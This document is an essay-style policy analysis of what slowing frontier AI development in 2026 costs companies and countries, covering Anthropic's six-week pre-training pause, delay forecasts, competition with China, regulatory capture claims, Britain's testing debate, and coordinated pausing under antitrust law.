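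This supports the claim that a developer can wait without losing its technical lead. The company still loses money and the experience of serving millions of users, which could affect its later models. But a policy meant to slow down dangerous abilities has to limit research as well as release, and a company acting alone has the most to lose from limiting research.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

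Anthropic accepted some of that loss in November, when it postponed the start of pre-training for its next model to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would wait longer if necessary.

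The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would delay dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group believes its forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. It also estimated the effect of making developers wait before they use each new model for AI research.

| Measure | Median delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
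|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain, and they are generous because they assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The comparison with the training delay is still useful. Six weeks without pre-training has little effect if researchers keep improving their methods, but a 14-day wait slows the research itself and applies again with each new model.

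Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week delay may be a real commercial sacrifice for Anthropic and still do very little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The main benefit would then come from what Anthropic does in that time to improve security and alignment.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how large the sacrifice was. One asked whether Anthropic might have reached a natural gap between training runs, with plenty of post-training left to do on existing models. Another replied that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work, which such a gap would explain less easily. Outsiders could settle the question if the company's embedded evaluators reported how it used its computing power during the six weeks.

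### What restrictions have cost so far

The companies' commercial results in 2026 do not suggest that short restrictions were ruinous. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April and lost two newer models to export controls for 18 days in June, but it still listed its shares in November, according to Lotz. By Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July, the month after the government's restrictions began.

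OpenAI's third quarter started in the middle of its 13-day preview of GPT-5.6. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the company's revenue that quarter was almost three times that of a year earlier. Growth may have stalled since then. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) put annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, though OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". GPT-6 Astra had been on general release since September, so the summer's preview is unlikely to have caused any stall.

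OpenAI also seems to have recovered quickly from a pause in training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to stop training its models temporarily. Less than two months after the attack, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and took first place on Epoch's index. But it may have finished most of Astra's training before the pause, so the pause could set back a later model instead.

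This evidence doesn't show how fast either company would have grown without the restrictions. Demand for AI rose so quickly that a company could have lost customers to a rival and still reported record sales. The restrictions were also short. A company that had to wait 90 days before every release, while its competitors did not, would face a much more serious problem.

### Losing ground to China

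Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (June 2026) warned that American limits on releases could slow innovation and let Chinese companies win at both developing and selling competing models abroad.

Chinese companies have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If Washington delayed every American release by 90 days, a seven-month lead in the public market would shrink to about four. Foreign customers would have a shorter wait for a Chinese model as good as the best American one they could buy, and some would stop waiting for the American one. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so a customer that downloads one can keep using it whatever either government decides.

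The American lead in research would shrink much less, as long as the companies kept working during the delay. A delay might even protect that lead, because Chinese developers cannot distil an American model until they can use it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Chinese companies were falling behind partly because Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder, though this is only one reader's impression. The delay would no longer protect the lead if Chinese developers got access through a preview partner.

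Unpredictable restrictions may do more damage abroad than delays. A foreign bank can plan around a model that arrives 30 days late much more easily than around an order like June's, which cut off every foreign user within hours. Reddy writes in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that American oversight has created uncertainty about who gets access to frontier models and strengthened the case for countries to have AI they control. If the American government wants to keep foreign customers, it should therefore tell them in advance how long a review can last and what would lead it to restrict a model already in use.

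### Secret rules and small companies

Large developers can absorb a delay more easily than small ones. OpenAI can keep selling its existing model while officials examine the new one. A start-up with one product and expenses of $10 million a month would spend $30 million during a 90-day hold before earning anything, and its investors may not be willing to cover that.

The White House's voluntary framework also puts companies that don't take part at a disadvantage, whatever their size. The government's cyber benchmark is classified, so, as Reddy explains, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by asking the government. Officials also help choose the partners who get early access. A company that takes part can therefore learn what the government wants and may gain well-connected customers before its competitors do.

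A coalition of more than 25 members, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. According to Stan, the coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories and leaves everyone else uninformed. Secrecy does have this effect, even if officials did not intend it, because a small developer cannot prepare for a test without knowing its purpose and passing standard. Developers of open-weight models have the most to lose from a surprise because they cannot withdraw a model after release.

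Most of this disadvantage comes from how the government designed the scheme. Besides publishing the rules, it could pay for the tests and give small developers the same deadlines and contacts as large ones. Exempting small companies altogether would save them money, but it would increase the risk to everyone else because a small company can also release a dangerous model.

### "Regulatory capture"

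Trump's adviser David Sacks objects to both the companies' proposals and their motives. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks answered that frontier companies were free to slow down. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, quotes him telling them to "stop pretending" they needed anyone's permission. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, presents this as a challenge the companies could not easily answer. In *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself.

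There is a good case for this suspicion. Anthropic already has a safety framework, a large safety staff and embedded evaluators, so a law requiring all three would cost it less than it would cost a new competitor. It also has experts who can help officials write the tests. A company that really believed its next model might be dangerous could delay it without a new law, as Anthropic did in November. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic.

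But even if a company may slow down, doing so alone might not work. Axios describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause.

The index example suggests that a leading developer can delay a release by a few weeks without losing too much, so Sacks is right that it needs no law to do that. His argument is much weaker when a company is asking for a long halt in research, because a company that stopped alone could lose its position without making anyone safer.

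Legislators can reduce the danger of regulatory capture by considering whom a law would burden. A law that applies only to the largest developers and lets independent evaluators publish their findings would mostly restrict the companies that asked for it. According to Lotz, Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. This suggests that Anthropic isn't only seeking a single convenient national rule, though its leaked bill would have overridden some state laws.

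### Britain's fear of losing access

A country without a leading developer may instead risk losing access to frontier models. On 6 December, the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls to require independent testing by law before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called such a requirement counter-productive and warned that Britain might lose that access. He said having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having players without rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

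The best version of his argument concerns safety as well as prosperity. The UK's AI Security Institute depends on early access that companies give voluntarily, and officials fear it could lose that access if a new regulator is created, according to Constantin. If companies responded to a legal duty by launching elsewhere and withholding their models from British testers, Britain would know less about the models despite its stronger law. Attackers abroad could still use those models to cause harm in Britain.

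Reynolds' critics include Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, who says Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. In November, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in the current system, including no legal powers to examine models, weak requirements for safety evidence before release, and no power to stop a dangerous model. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had also said that testing before release should become the norm.

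The White House interrupted voluntary access in September even though Britain had passed no law requiring it, so keeping testing voluntary does not guarantee that the institute will see the next model. A legal duty could make access more or less secure, depending on how much companies would give up to avoid it. The British market is valuable but much smaller than the American or European one, and a company that withdrew would also send a warning to other governments.

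Britain could reduce the risk by accepting tests a company had already passed in the United States or the EU, and asking only for the results and any extra tests British officials thought necessary. Selling in Britain would then add little cost, and few companies would have a reason to leave. Reynolds' argument is strongest against a demanding law that only Britain adopts.

### Rules that competitors share

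*Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter from employees of the leading AI companies, argued for shared rules and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The employees wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories of an open letter calling for the ability to pace frontier AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reproduces an early count of signatures, with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI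 and 1.9% at Google, including Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Its absence matters because one large developer that refuses to slow down can put pressure on all the others.

The letter's supporters endorsed preparation but did not have to agree that anyone should slow down yet. This helps explain why so many people signed, but it also makes the signatures weak evidence of what the companies would accept. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter badly understated the danger.

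On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they ask the companies to negotiate the terms together and let third parties verify that everyone keeps to them. They do not see the framework as a replacement for law, but they expect AI to advance faster than governments can respond.

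*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, shows how such an agreement might work. Developers would pause together when tests found dangerous abilities. A company that reported a bad result would lose less ground to its rivals, so it would have less reason to hide the result. But a company that was behind might exaggerate a danger to stop the leader, which is one reason to have independent evaluators confirm the tests.

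Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to this kind of agreement. Competition authorities are suspicious when rivals agree to hold back products, because customers usually end up with less choice and higher prices. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, expected a coordinated slowdown to raise many antitrust issues. State legislators can ask companies to cooperate but cannot exempt them from federal law. Saunders reports that members of Congress had already written the antitrust bill the laboratories wanted, but House leaders scheduled a vote on data centres' electricity costs instead. Speaker Mike Johnson said that week that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe, but that is hard to do together if their lawyers tell them not to discuss it.

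A narrow antitrust exemption could let companies agree on tests, safeguards and the conditions for a pause, while still forbidding them to discuss prices or divide up customers. A law that required every developer to wait would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be following a rule instead of making a deal. It would also bind a company that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

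No American law can bind Chinese developers, so a long slowdown would need an agreement between the two governments. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argues that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Amodei wants Washington to seek such coordination while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that he gave no details. A hotline would help the two countries respond to an accident, but it would not require either government to delay a model.

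Governments could easily check an agreement about release dates, because anyone can see when a company starts selling a model. They would find it much harder to check an agreement about training or internal research, where a country could gain the most by cheating. Inspectors would need access to data centres and records that both governments regard as sensitive.

People who want to slow AI down disagree about how much the United States can do before it has an agreement with China. Amodei opposes a general pause and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland argues that making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to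 race ahead, the group would have American companies resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.
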